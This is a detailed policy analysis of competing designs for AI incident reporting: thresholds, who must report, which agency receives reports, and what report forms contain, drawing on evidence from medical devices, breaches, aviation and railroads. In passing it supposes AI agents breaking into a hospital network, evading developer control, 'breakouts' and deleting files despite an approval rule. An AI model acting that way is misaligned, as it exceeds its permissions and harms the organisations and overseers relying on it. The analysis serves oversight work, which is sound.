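Some disputes over scope are about which harms a government should care about, so better drafting cannot settle them. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 12 countries discussed AI incidents in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the session and describes a "moving boundary" between what is and isn't an incident. Depending on the law or framework, a reporting duty may miss early warnings or collect too much noise.

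Participants identified three points on which definitions conflict:

- whether an event must cause proven damage, or whether near misses and hazards count too
- whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with deepfakes
- whether to include diffuse effects with no single cause, such as rapid job losses from automation

The institutes' designs mostly agree on the second point. The AIIRH and CSET both use the OECD's definition, which covers misuse, and Ortega is particularly worried about misuse. On the third, CSET excludes systemic risks, but job losses that have already happened are harder to classify because the OECD's definition includes harm to communities. The designs differ most on the first point.

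The Future Society also compares four existing definitions, showing how much exact wording matters. It summarizes California's SB 53 as covering episodes in which a model causes or enables severe harm, including by evading its developer's control. That description seems to include the Hugging Face breach, but California officials excluded it.

The Future Society recommends defining incidents broadly and increasing reporting duties with severity, to balance the risks of too much and too little reporting. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could voluntarily report near misses and early warnings. The idea attracted notable support in the discussion, though The Future Society does not present it as a consensus. It would reconcile much of what Croxton and colleagues want with what Thierer wants, because the agency could receive reports of almost anything while requiring very few.

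It would also make reports of the most instructive near misses optional. A company whose agent broke into a hospital network, and whose engineers stopped it just in time, could legally say nothing. CSET's rule would require a report of that event, but also of many trivial ones. A duty based on how severe the harm could have been would cover the hospital break-in and exclude the trivial events, but someone at the company would have to judge what might have happened. Ortega wanted to spare the people on call that judgement.

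## Deciding who must report and who may

A threshold determines which events count, but somebody still has to notice an event and tell the agency. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first. A software company sold the hospital the chatbot, which runs on a large developer's model. The chatbot tells a man having a heart attack to wait. The developer may have the model's logs but doesn't know that anyone fell ill. The hospital, as the deployer (the organisation using the AI system), knows what happened to the man but not why the chatbot got it wrong. A nurse may have noticed the same mistake a week earlier, and the man's family may know only that he waited too long.

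Three of the designs give distinct answers on which of these people and organisations should report. (CLTR's plan for Britain mostly postpones the question by starting with the government's own use of AI.)

### Three models

CSET would legally require providers and operators of AI systems to report "covered incidents" and let them report others voluntarily. In the example, this applies to the developer, the software company and the hospital. The family could report through the citizen channel, which CSET wants the groups most harmed by biased AI systems to help design.

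The three channels are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Organisations often don't report incidents unless they have to, and mandatory rules don't cover kinds of harm that their drafters did not foresee. CSET also thinks a voluntary channel might make companies less hostile to the mandatory one.

The main gap is that CSET does not specify exactly who must report. It places the duty on "relevant AI actors" and borrows UNESCO's definition of an AI actor, which covers anyone involved in any stage of a system's life, including individual programmers, universities and end users. A legal duty on all of them would be absurd, and CSET leaves it to later research to narrow the group. It is also unclear whether the developer, the software company and the hospital would each have to report the heart attack, or whether one report would be enough.

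Croxton and colleagues propose that the voluntary AIIRH accept reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public. Robusto adds whistleblowers and people harmed by AI. The nurse could therefore report to the hub without asking the hospital, and the memos call for protection against retaliation if she did.

Croxton and colleagues expect companies to report because doing so builds public trust, improves safety across the industry and earns favour with enforcement agencies. The last reason is hard to reconcile with confidentiality, since an agency can't favour a company for reporting if it doesn't know that the company reported. Access to data is a more promising incentive. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports might see other contributors' reports sooner or in more detail than companies that refused. The software company might then learn that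 its chatbot had made the same mistake at another hospital. But Croxton and colleagues don't say how much a company must contribute, so a developer might file one trivial report and read everyone else's.

The Future Society told Bloomberg Government that its proposed duty to report severe incidents would cover "high-consequence" events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting operational failures, such as near misses, would be voluntary. Somebody would have to report a hospital patient's death, but it is less clear whether they would have to report a badly damaged heart, because serious injury is on neither list. The Future Society describes a database for companies but does not specify whether the duty would fall on the developer, the hospital or both.

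| | CSET | AIIRH | The Future Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must report covered incidents, may report others | May report | Probably must report the gravest events, may report others |
| Deployer | Must report covered incidents, may report others | May report | Unclear whether the duty applies |
| Employee | May report, with no separate rules | May report, with protection from retaliation | Not specified |
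| User or member of the public | May report through the citizen channel | May report | Not specified |
| Main gap | Which actors and incidents the duty covers | What happens if a company stays silent | Which companies have the duty, and whether it covers serious injury |

### What a legal duty achieves

Medical devices offer the longest test of a duty to report. The FDA began taking voluntary reports in 1973, and manufacturers and importers had to report from 1984. According to the National Academies, device manufacturers now account for 93% of the reports and volunteers for about 3%. Wei and Heim cite a similar estimate, that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch database because the law requires them to. An agency that relied on volunteers would probably hear about far fewer failures, though neither figure shows how many failures go unreported.

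The device rules also settle two questions that the AI designs leave open. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices must report, so the maker and the hospital may both have to do so. The duty also covers any malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This is close to requiring reports of serious near misses, which The Future Society would leave voluntary.

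Companies do report malfunctions in large numbers under this duty. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Malfunctions made up 65% of them.

The same study shows that a duty to report does not guarantee timely reports. Manufacturers have 30 days to report, and they filed 71% of the reports on time and almost 14% late. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, those on the riskiest devices were late most often, at 22.4%, compared with 6.9% for the safest class. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports. Advanced AI is also a concentrated industry, so one slow developer could delay much of the information an agency needs.

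Babic and colleagues studied 823 devices that use AI and found only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports, but its own breakdown by product type contradicts this.) These two products may have had more reports because their makers were more diligent about reporting or because more people used them, not necessarily because they were worse than the others.

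None of the reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not indicate whether the person who noticed the problem was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The FDA's categories are death, injury and malfunction, which suit a broken hip implant better than an AI system. A diagnostic model may get gradually worse as a hospital's patients change, or make more mistakes with one ethnic group, without breaking down. A manufacturer trying to comply with the law could still overlook such a problem.

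CSET's main example of mandatory reporting applied to AI comes from cars. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The order very likely explains much of the increase, though more cars also had these systems by 2023. The comparison also exaggerates the increase, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports.

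### Evidence from data breaches

Research on data breaches tries to measure whether a duty to report reduces harm, which none of these figures shows. Every US state requires companies to tell people about breaches of their data, but the provisions differ and states adopted them in different years. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used these differences to estimate the effect of each provision on identity theft. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari combined several states without it into an artificial comparison state whose rate of identity theft complaints closely matched the adopting state's rate before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

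| What the law requires | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Tell the people affected (the basic duty) | −5.6% |
| Also tell the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Tell people within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Let victims sue | −3.4% |
| Report stolen encrypted data if the thieves also took the key | −11.5% |
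| Report even when the company judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

Wei and Heim quote slightly larger effects than the published ones, 10.1% for telling the attorney general and 13.1% for closing the encryption loophole. Kesari estimated each provision separately, so a state that adopted both should not expect the sum of the two effects.

Kesari's method cannot isolate the reason for the effect, but the pattern suggests that warnings help people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit before a thief can use their details. If so, much of the benefit may not carry over to AI. The man in the emergency department could do nothing useful with a notice that arrived a month later. The encryption result is more encouraging, because the California legislators who closed the loophole mainly expected companies to improve their encryption. An AI reporting duty might similarly lead developers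 to fix a specific weakness so that they would have nothing to report.

The last row of the table seems to favour The Future Society's narrow duty over a broad one. Kesari suggests that companies may invest more in security if good security lets them avoid a damaging disclosure. A duty that applies regardless of how small the risk is removes that reward. But these laws require companies to tell the public, and a confidential report to an agency would damage a company's reputation much less.

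Kesari cites a study by Sullivan and Maniff that also found fewer identity theft complaints where companies had to notify regulators, but more where the law had encryption rules or let companies skip reporting low-risk breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler found that breach laws had no effect on identity theft. All these studies rely on reported identity theft, which is only a fraction of the total. The benefit of notifying a regulator is the safest of Kesari's findings to build on, since Sullivan and Maniff found it with a different method.

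### Why pilots report and railroads stay out

Supporters of voluntary reporting usually cite aviation's ASRS, which worked and collected two million reports. Sceptics cite the railroad version, which struggled and which only 23 companies had joined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts reports and the other counts companies.

Individuals report to ASRS, so a pilot, mechanic or cabin crew member who notices a hazard can write to NASA without involving the airline. Wei and Heim credit both the limits on how the FAA can use the reports and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. People also have some reason to think reporting is worthwhile, since ASRS regularly gives feedback on hazards and has turned up information that no other source had.

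The railroad system, called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), began as a pilot in 2007 and also collects reports from employees. But employees can use it only if their employer has joined, so a railroad can keep its whole workforce out by not joining. NASA explains that the regulator, the railroad and labour representatives draw up an agreement for each site, which sets out everyone's rights and the conditions for protecting an employee who reports.

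Only 23 of the 800 railroads joined the close call system, but they employed almost a quarter of the eligible workers. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the railroads outside the system employed about 77%. FreightWaves lists the members as nine passenger railroads, one mid-sized freight railroad and 13 small ones, so none of the largest freight companies took part.

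The railroads that stayed out were concerned about confidentiality and said they already had similar systems, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2022). Members that GAO interviewed were more positive and said that C3RS had given them more safety information and a better safety culture. One of the largest railroads has since tried C3RS in a pilot, and the Federal Railroad Administration had the pilot evaluated to draw lessons for others. This suggests that C3RS can work where it operates, and that its main problem is persuading employers to join.

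Like the railroads, AI companies are reluctant to share technical details, have internal systems for tracking failures, and worry about who would see their reports. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none, as Wei and Heim point out. AI incidents also happen in many industries, so an agency would have to win the trust of hospitals and banks as well as developers.

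The AIIRH would let employees report without their employer's agreement, which avoids the railroads' main mistake. But it would offer them less than ASRS offers pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so a promise not to use a report for enforcement is valuable. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, so protecting them only from the regulator would not be enough.

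Voluntary participation also matters more when an industry has few companies. If the pilots of one airline never wrote to NASA, other pilots who flew the same aircraft would probably report the same faults. But if a leading AI developer stayed out of the AIIRH, there might be nobody else who could report a dangerous capability in its unreleased models. The government would then learn of it only if the developer had a duty to report it or a whistleblower came forward.

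### What the public can add

Members of the public rarely take their problems to the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission survey of consumers who had reported problems with products. Of these, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency, with some telling more than one. In the hospital example, the family would most likely complain to the hospital. The developer might never hear about the complaint, and the agency almost certainly wouldn't.

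Many large developers currently hear from users directly because they run their own chatbots, but Wei and Heim expect more products to come from intermediaries that combine models from several developers. Those intermediaries would then receive the complaints, and a reporting duty on developers alone would not cover them. This is a good reason to extend the duty to deployers. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, gave Bloomberg Government another reason. He argues that suppliers have a stronger incentive to prevent AI failures if the businesses that use their products have to disclose those failures.

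A public channel can be useful even if it supplies only a small share of reports. NHTSA takes complaints from drivers through its website and uses them to detect defects, open investigations and start recalls. In a study of an emergency department, also cited by Wei and Heim, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified some too.

The most precise evidence on extra reporting channels comes from data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. Dolbeer estimated that 91% of collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's database. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that the FAA had already received from someone else. An extra channel can therefore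 be worthwhile even when it mostly covers known events, because a second witness may have seen something different.

However, air traffic staff are trained professionals, so the study is stronger evidence for having several channels than for including a citizen channel. A bird strike is also usually obvious to the pilot, whereas someone turned down for a rental may not know that software scored their application. CSET's citizen channel would probably work better for chatbots, which people know they are using, than for systems that make decisions about people without their knowledge.

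Reports from the public can also be hard to investigate. The maker of the glucose monitor in Babic and colleagues' data told the FDA that one user had refused to troubleshoot the problem, and another report describes repeated follow-ups that got no reply. An agency that took such reports directly would face the same difficulty and would lack the company's knowledge of the product.

A reporting duty on companies can partly solve this by turning complaints into reports. In 2018 a woman told the maker of the glucose monitor that her husband, who used it, had died. The death turned out to be unrelated to the device, but the company still filed a report with the FDA. She did not need to know that the FDA collected such reports, or how to write one. A separate public channel is most useful when companies fail to pass complaints on. If forty families complain to the agency about the same hospital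 chatbot, and neither the hospitals nor the developer has filed a report, the agency knows which organizations to contact.

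## Choosing the agency that receives reports

Those forty families need an agency to write to. In the United States, the FDA might take their complaints if it classed the hospital's chatbot as a medical device, but a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers has no obvious regulator. Several designs therefore name one body to receive reports about AI in any setting. Castro and Croxton et al. each chose part of the US Commerce Department, and Shaffer Shane chose the UK's DSIT. All three proposals date from 2024, and some of the bodies they relied on have changed substantially since.

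### Regulators and neutral bodies

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually run the systems that require companies to report, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run voluntary ones.

A regulator can act on the reports it receives. If the FDA learned that a chatbot was telling heart attack patients to wait, it could order a recall, whereas NIST could only publish advice. A regulator can also penalise companies that fail to report, and a legal duty to report has little effect without penalties. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to regulators.

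The usual argument against sending reports to regulators is that companies fear them. Regulators may also prefer not to hear bad news. If a regulator approved the triage chatbot in January and had 200 reports of missed heart attacks by June, the reports would reflect badly on the decision to approve the chatbot as well as on the chatbot itself. Officials who wanted to protect themselves could discourage reports, without hiding any, by designing a long form and never advertising the hotline. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes have a reason to avoid asking for reports that could damage their reputations, and that other agencies face less of this pressure.

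An industry's failures can embarrass an agency whose job is to promote that industry, even if it has never fined anyone. NASA makes a good recipient for pilots' reports partly because it has little to lose when an airline looks bad.

### NIST and the AI centre inside it

Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it sets technical standards, works closely with industry and cannot punish anyone. President Biden's executive order on AI had also given it a larger role in testing AI systems. Finally, NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which Robusto also counts as experience with incident reporting.

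President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but NIST has since taken on more relevant work. The current administration's AI Action Plan calls for it to work with industry to include AI in incident response standards and frameworks (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people took part in a workshop on this in May 2026, and NIST's subsequent report covers misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. The case for choosing NIST for its expertise is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

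The vulnerability database is limited evidence that NIST could receive AI incident reports, because NIST's experts analyse records that somebody else has collected. The entries come from a separate list, which the non-profit MITRE maintains with money from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST would have to learn how to take a confidential account from an engineer who fears dismissal.

Castro preferred the AI Safety Institute, then a new unit within NIST. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the AIIRH, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence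 (CAISSI), in line with the September order on terminology that Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

The centre's mandate suits some reports much better than others. The version in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, so a developer that found a dangerous capability would know whom to contact. But the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the mandate mentions neither discrimination nor any role in receiving incident reports. Croxton and colleagues rejected CISA partly because it lacked expertise in discrimination, and the same objection now applies to Castro's choice of the centre.

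The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A public list of American AI failures would help foreign officials argue for regulating American technologies, so the centre might not be eager to compile one.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, presents a larger difficulty. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. When the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, the Commerce Department formally took the decision and the centre played only a peripheral part.

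This weakens the case for NIST in a way its supporters could hardly have foreseen in 2024. NIST still cannot punish a company, but its parent, the Department of Commerce, can block a model, and Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff share credible threats with the department's leaders. A laboratory that told the hub in confidence about a model's new hacking ability could therefore have that model blocked. Aviation reports go to NASA, which is more separate from the regulator because it is outside the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. To offer companies similar reassurance, a hub at NIST would need a legal barrier between its staff and the rest of Commerce.

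### CISA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon

CISA already funds and manages several reporting systems, so Croxton and colleagues considered it as an alternative. They saw no reason to think it could deal with algorithmic discrimination or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The breakouts of 2026 make CISA look more suitable than it did then, since it routinely handles intrusions into other people's networks. In August 2026 a report called on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). But CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies to fill in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It has also had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House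 touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, would be a broader host. Croxton and colleagues mention the department's efforts to reduce the risk that AI helps people build weapons, which answers half of their objection to CISA. The other half remains because that work would not prepare officials to judge whether a tenant-screening system discriminates.

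Security agencies' habit of secrecy may also hinder learning about safety. Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of a security weakness can help attackers, but organisations learn to avoid a safety hazard when others share its details. An official used to guarding information about security weaknesses might withhold a hazard report that every hospital should read.

The administration is nevertheless moving towards defence and intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hoefer notes that Emil Michael, the under secretary designing its disclosure process, works at the Pentagon. Their roles do not settle which agency will receive the reports.

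If the Pentagon received incident reports, it could handle classified details and respond quickly to a foreign attack. But tenants wrongly rejected by an AI system would be unlikely to write to the Pentagon, so it would learn little about such cases. The Pentagon also buys AI systems, so developers would be reporting their failures to a potential customer.

### DSIT in Britain

Shaffer Shane chose DSIT because somebody has to look across Britain's separate sector regulators, and a central function in DSIT could do so. Neutrality had little to do with the choice.

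DSIT would have a conflict of interest in receiving the reports, because it helps write the AI policies that they would test. The plan also begins with the government's own AI systems, so if a faulty model stopped thousands of people's benefits, one department would be reporting the error to another under the same prime minister. Shaffer Shane suggests that the government might publish such reports, which would make them harder to suppress.

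DSIT also contains the AI Security Institute, whose staff could interpret a report about a misaligned agent. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American and British institutes have thus both moved towards security. This change weakens Castro's case for choosing the institute itself more than it weakens Shaffer Shane's case for choosing the whole department, with the institute as one user of the reports.

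### One database, a federated framework or a single entry point

Choosing a host also means deciding how much of the work it should do. In a centralised system, everyone reports to one agency, which keeps one database. The AIIRH would work this way, with voluntary reporting. Slides that Carnegie Mellon University (2026) presented at NIST's workshop describe a mandatory version, in which a federally overseen repository would collect first-hand reports that officials could investigate.

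A central agency would pool reports from every industry, but its analysts may know little about medicine or banking. Existing reporting duties would also remain unless Congress changed them, so the maker of an AI medical device would have to report to both the FDA and the central agency.

CSET's federated framework would leave more of the work with existing agencies, such as the FDA for hospitals and financial regulators for banks. CSET does not say which body should set their shared minimum requirements.

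Under Castro's plan for a "national database", many reports would still go to existing databases. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, would go on recording unsafe products and would add whether AI was the cause. The AI Safety Institute would standardise these records and combine them in a "supra-database". Companies would have little new to do, but some agency would have to receive reports of incidents that no existing agency covers. CSET makes this criticism of an earlier National AI Advisory Committee proposal for companies to report to existing regulators. CSET's own framework would need a default recipient for the same reason.

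A shared reporting standard can become inconsistent when states adapt it, as happened with American hospitals. The non-profit National Quality Forum wrote a list of serious events that hospitals should report, and more than half the states based mandatory systems on it. Some states used the list as written, while others removed or reworded events, or used it only as a starting point for their own lists. Researchers then struggled to combine the results into national figures.

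CSET takes this as evidence for a federated framework, but it also shows a weakness of one. The states adapted a common standard, roughly as CSET wants agencies to do, and no central body could stop a state from deleting an event. A federated framework for AI will have the same problem unless its minimum requirements bind the agencies that use it.

NIST could write those requirements, but it has no power to impose them on the FDA. Its lack of authority reassures those who report voluntarily, but also makes it poorly suited to lead a federation of agencies. Congress could get around this by setting the minimum requirements in law and leaving the technical details to NIST.

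People also often don't know whom to tell, and a single entry point solves that problem. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and passes each one to the responsible agency. For example, it sends pollution reports to the Environmental Protection Agency and train accident reports to the Federal Railroad Administration. An AI version would let the nurse who noticed the chatbot's mistake make one report without first working out whether the chatbot was legally a medical device.

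Forwarding alone does not give the government a national view of incidents, because each agency may still store its reports in its own format. Companies also still have to file duplicate paperwork unless the agencies agree that one report satisfies all their rules. Forwarding would work best as the public entry point to a federated framework in which the agencies share minimum requirements.

### What happened to cyber reporting

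US cybersecurity shows what happens when agencies write their own rules first. The table gives some of the requirements that CSET described in 2024.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | CISA | 1 hour |
| Banks | Their federal regulator | 36 hours |
| Federally insured credit unions | National Credit Union Administration | 72 hours |
| Operators of critical infrastructure, once CISA's rule is final | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |

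In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies. Congress ordered some of the newer requirements, but agencies were developing most of them on their own, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

A large bank whose computers are locked by ransomware must tell its banking regulator within 36 hours. If the bank is publicly traded, it must also consider the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules. Once CISA's rule takes effect, a bank that pays the ransom may also have to send CISA separate reports on the attack and the payment. The staff who know what happened would be writing these reports while still trying to restore the computers.

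CSET treats cybersecurity rules as a model for AI because they give clear instructions and deadlines. Each rule may well be clear to the organisations it covers, but problems arise when several rules with different deadlines and definitions apply to the same attack.

Despite the 45 requirements, no general federal rule made operators of critical infrastructure report attacks, so Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and told CISA to write one. More than four years later, Poireault (2026), in *US*, found that key details were still uncertain. The rule was awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Once the rule takes effect, CISA will have a duty to enforce it, which will make the agency a less neutral recipient of reports than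 it was when Croxton and colleagues considered it.

AI incident reporting is also starting to split across separate rules, with three state laws, a separate federal process on the way, and older reporting duties for cars and medical devices. Agreeing on shared minimum requirements now would probably be much easier than reconciling dozens of rules later.

### Tests for a proposed host

A legislator comparing candidates could ask six questions:

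1. **Can the host, or the department above it, harm a company that reports voluntarily?** NIST cannot, but Commerce can.
2. **Would a serious report embarrass the host?** DSIT would be exposed when the government's own AI failed, and a regulator would be exposed when it had approved the product.
3. **Does it understand the full range of harms it would hear about?** CISA and CAISSI suit reports of break-ins, but neither is an obvious judge of discrimination.
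4. **Can it reach the people who see incidents?** CAISSI has good contacts among large developers. But people had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, so many witnesses will have no such contact.
5. **Can it make other agencies collect comparable information and accept one report for several duties?** NIST would need help from Congress.
6. **Will it last?** The unit Castro chose has changed its name twice, and a commerce secretary was able to remake it. Croxton and colleagues wanted to establish the AIIRH by statute partly to give it more permanence.

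No candidate passes all six, and the first and fifth are hard to satisfy together, so it may be better to divide the work. NIST could receive voluntary reports behind a legal barrier, while regulators enforced the duty to report serious harm and a single entry point served the public. Another body could investigate incidents. A bipartisan bill would create a separate review board for cyber and AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The drawback is that several agencies would have to cooperate, which the cyber regulators have found difficult.

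## Writing the report form

Agencies can pool their reports only if the reports contain the same kinds of information. Suppose a hospital regulator records which version of a model gave a dangerous answer, while a banking regulator records only the name of the company that sold the software. Nobody could tell whether one faulty update had caused problems in both industries. A shared form would prevent this, but each extra field takes time to fill in and may expose something a company wants to keep secret.

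### CSET's nine components

CSET's January 2025 paper lists nine components that a mandatory report should contain.

| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic and financial, reputational, public interest, human and fundamental rights, psychological |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, other factors |
| Severity factors | Level of severity, remediability, distribution of harm, exposed population size, duration, frequency, optionality |
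| Technical information | System card, model card, datasheet |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose of the system, sector, start and end dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards and policies |
| Entities and individuals | Organisations that provided or operated the system, people and organisations it affected |
| Incident response | What the organisation did afterwards, such as shutting the system down |
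| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles |

To build the list, CSET compared 14 AI databases, guidelines and research papers. (The paper gives the number as twelve in one place but lists 14.) None of them covered all nine components. The databases, which rely mostly on news reports, had plenty of information about harm but much less about its severity or how the AI systems worked.

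CSET then looked at seven reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. These kept better records of near misses and of the safeguards in place when something went wrong. Records of safeguards show which precautions failed. For example, if an AI agent deleted a company's files despite a rule that a person must approve every deletion, writing the same rule again will not help.

The categories of harm come from the OECD, whose list was the most comprehensive that CSET found. One event can belong to several categories. For example, facial recognition at the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian customers as likely shoplifters. A report on this could record harm to their rights, psychological harm and economic loss.

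CSET separates technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm, but the division does not quite achieve this because both groups include deliberate acts. The technical factors include data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model's training data, and the other factors include intentional abuse as well as weak management.

The seven severity factors are:

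- level of severity: how acutely the harm affected people
- remediability: whether anyone can restore those people to a position at least as good as before
- distribution of harm: whether it fell disproportionately on a person, group or population
- exposed population size: how many people the event harmed
- duration: how long they experienced the harm
- frequency: how often they experienced it
- optionality: whether they could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output

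Rating severity requires several factors because harm can be severe in different ways. A system that overcharges a million customers by a dollar affects far more people than one that wrongly bars a single tenant from a home, but the overcharge is easy to refund.

CSET does not combine the factors into a severity scale. A death is clearly severe, but people, organisations and governments judge many other harms differently depending on their laws, their society and the time, so CSET leaves a scale for later research. Hospitals and transport agencies already use scales that rank outcomes from mild injuries to deaths, and security experts score software weaknesses from zero to ten.

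Without a severity scale, an agency would have seven facts about each event but no rule for deciding which report to handle first. The Future Society's idea of increasing a company's duties with an incident's severity would also need a way to measure severity. A crude scale that officials revised every year might be better than none.

The list also lacks the usage figures that officials would need to judge how common a failure is. Despite its name, "exposed population size" covers only the people an event harmed, not everyone who used the system or was subject to its decisions.

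### How much to require

Croxton and colleagues would let contributors to the AIIRH provide as much detail as they liked but "require as little as possible". They worry that companies will stay away if reporting might expose sensitive information or take too much staff time. They single out only two subjects for a report to cover: whether the event arose by itself or from deliberate misuse, and what harm it caused or could plausibly cause.

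CSET is closer to this position than its long list of components suggests. It would make them optional for voluntary reporters, and members of the public could use a short form about what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. The two designs differ substantially only over mandatory reports, which the AIIRH does not have.

A very short form moves work from the reporter to the agency. If a laboratory writes only that its model gave someone useful advice on making a nerve agent, the hub's staff will have to ask which version did so, when, and whether the laboratory has fixed the problem. Croxton and colleagues would let staff follow up credible threats. Such follow-up is manageable for a few dozen reports a month but much harder for thousands.

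The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 is a compromise between the two, with 29 criteria, or fields, of which only seven are mandatory. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incidents monitor, its framework for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others to fill gaps.

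| Mandatory field | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Title | Free text |
| Description | Free text |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | One or more of seven options, including direct cause, contributing factor, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse" |
| Submitter | Details such as role, email address, affiliation and relation to the incident |
| Supporting material | Text, links or uploaded files |
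| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or other |
| Type of harm | The same seven categories as CSET's, or other |

The 22 optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A reporter could therefore complete the form without identifying the system that failed, in which case the agency could not connect the report with others about the same system. Perset and colleagues say that other reporting systems may want to make more fields mandatory, and the fields named here would be a sensible start.

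Some of the mandatory fields are also hard to fill in. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, but a person whose loan application was rejected may not know what part software played, let alone whether it was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

The option "overreliance and intentional misuse" is particularly awkward because it would cover both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong advice too readily and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Croxton and colleagues want reports to record this distinction above all others. A reporter could explain in free text which of the two happened, but a count of the answers would not separate them.

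The severity field provides the scale that CSET's form lacks. However, the reporter chooses the level, and a company has a reason to choose a low one. There is also no option for a near miss, which the OECD treats as a hazard. CSET's form includes near misses but not hazards. If one agency used this form and another used CSET's, nobody could reliably combine their counts of near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's draft template for reports under the EU AI Act with the CSET and OECD forms and found that the Commission's template requires relatively little information about causes at first. A company says what went wrong and gives a likely cause, and it can leave the root cause for a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. But they think some fields, such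 as the number of people harmed, may be better left for a later submission.

### Model cards and what they leave out

Companies are most likely to resist CSET's technical information component, which would require organisations to submit system or model cards, along with datasheets. A model card describes a model's intended use and the data its developer used to train and test it. A system card covers the whole product, including its data, models and code. A datasheet describes the training data in more detail, including its contents, collection method and suitable uses.

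With these documents, an investigator could check whether a hospital had used a model for something its developer never intended, or whether the developer had tested the model on patients like the ones it failed. An agency with many reports could also look for patterns. Sidhu and colleagues suggest it might find that models without a certain safeguard were involved in a disproportionate share of harm.

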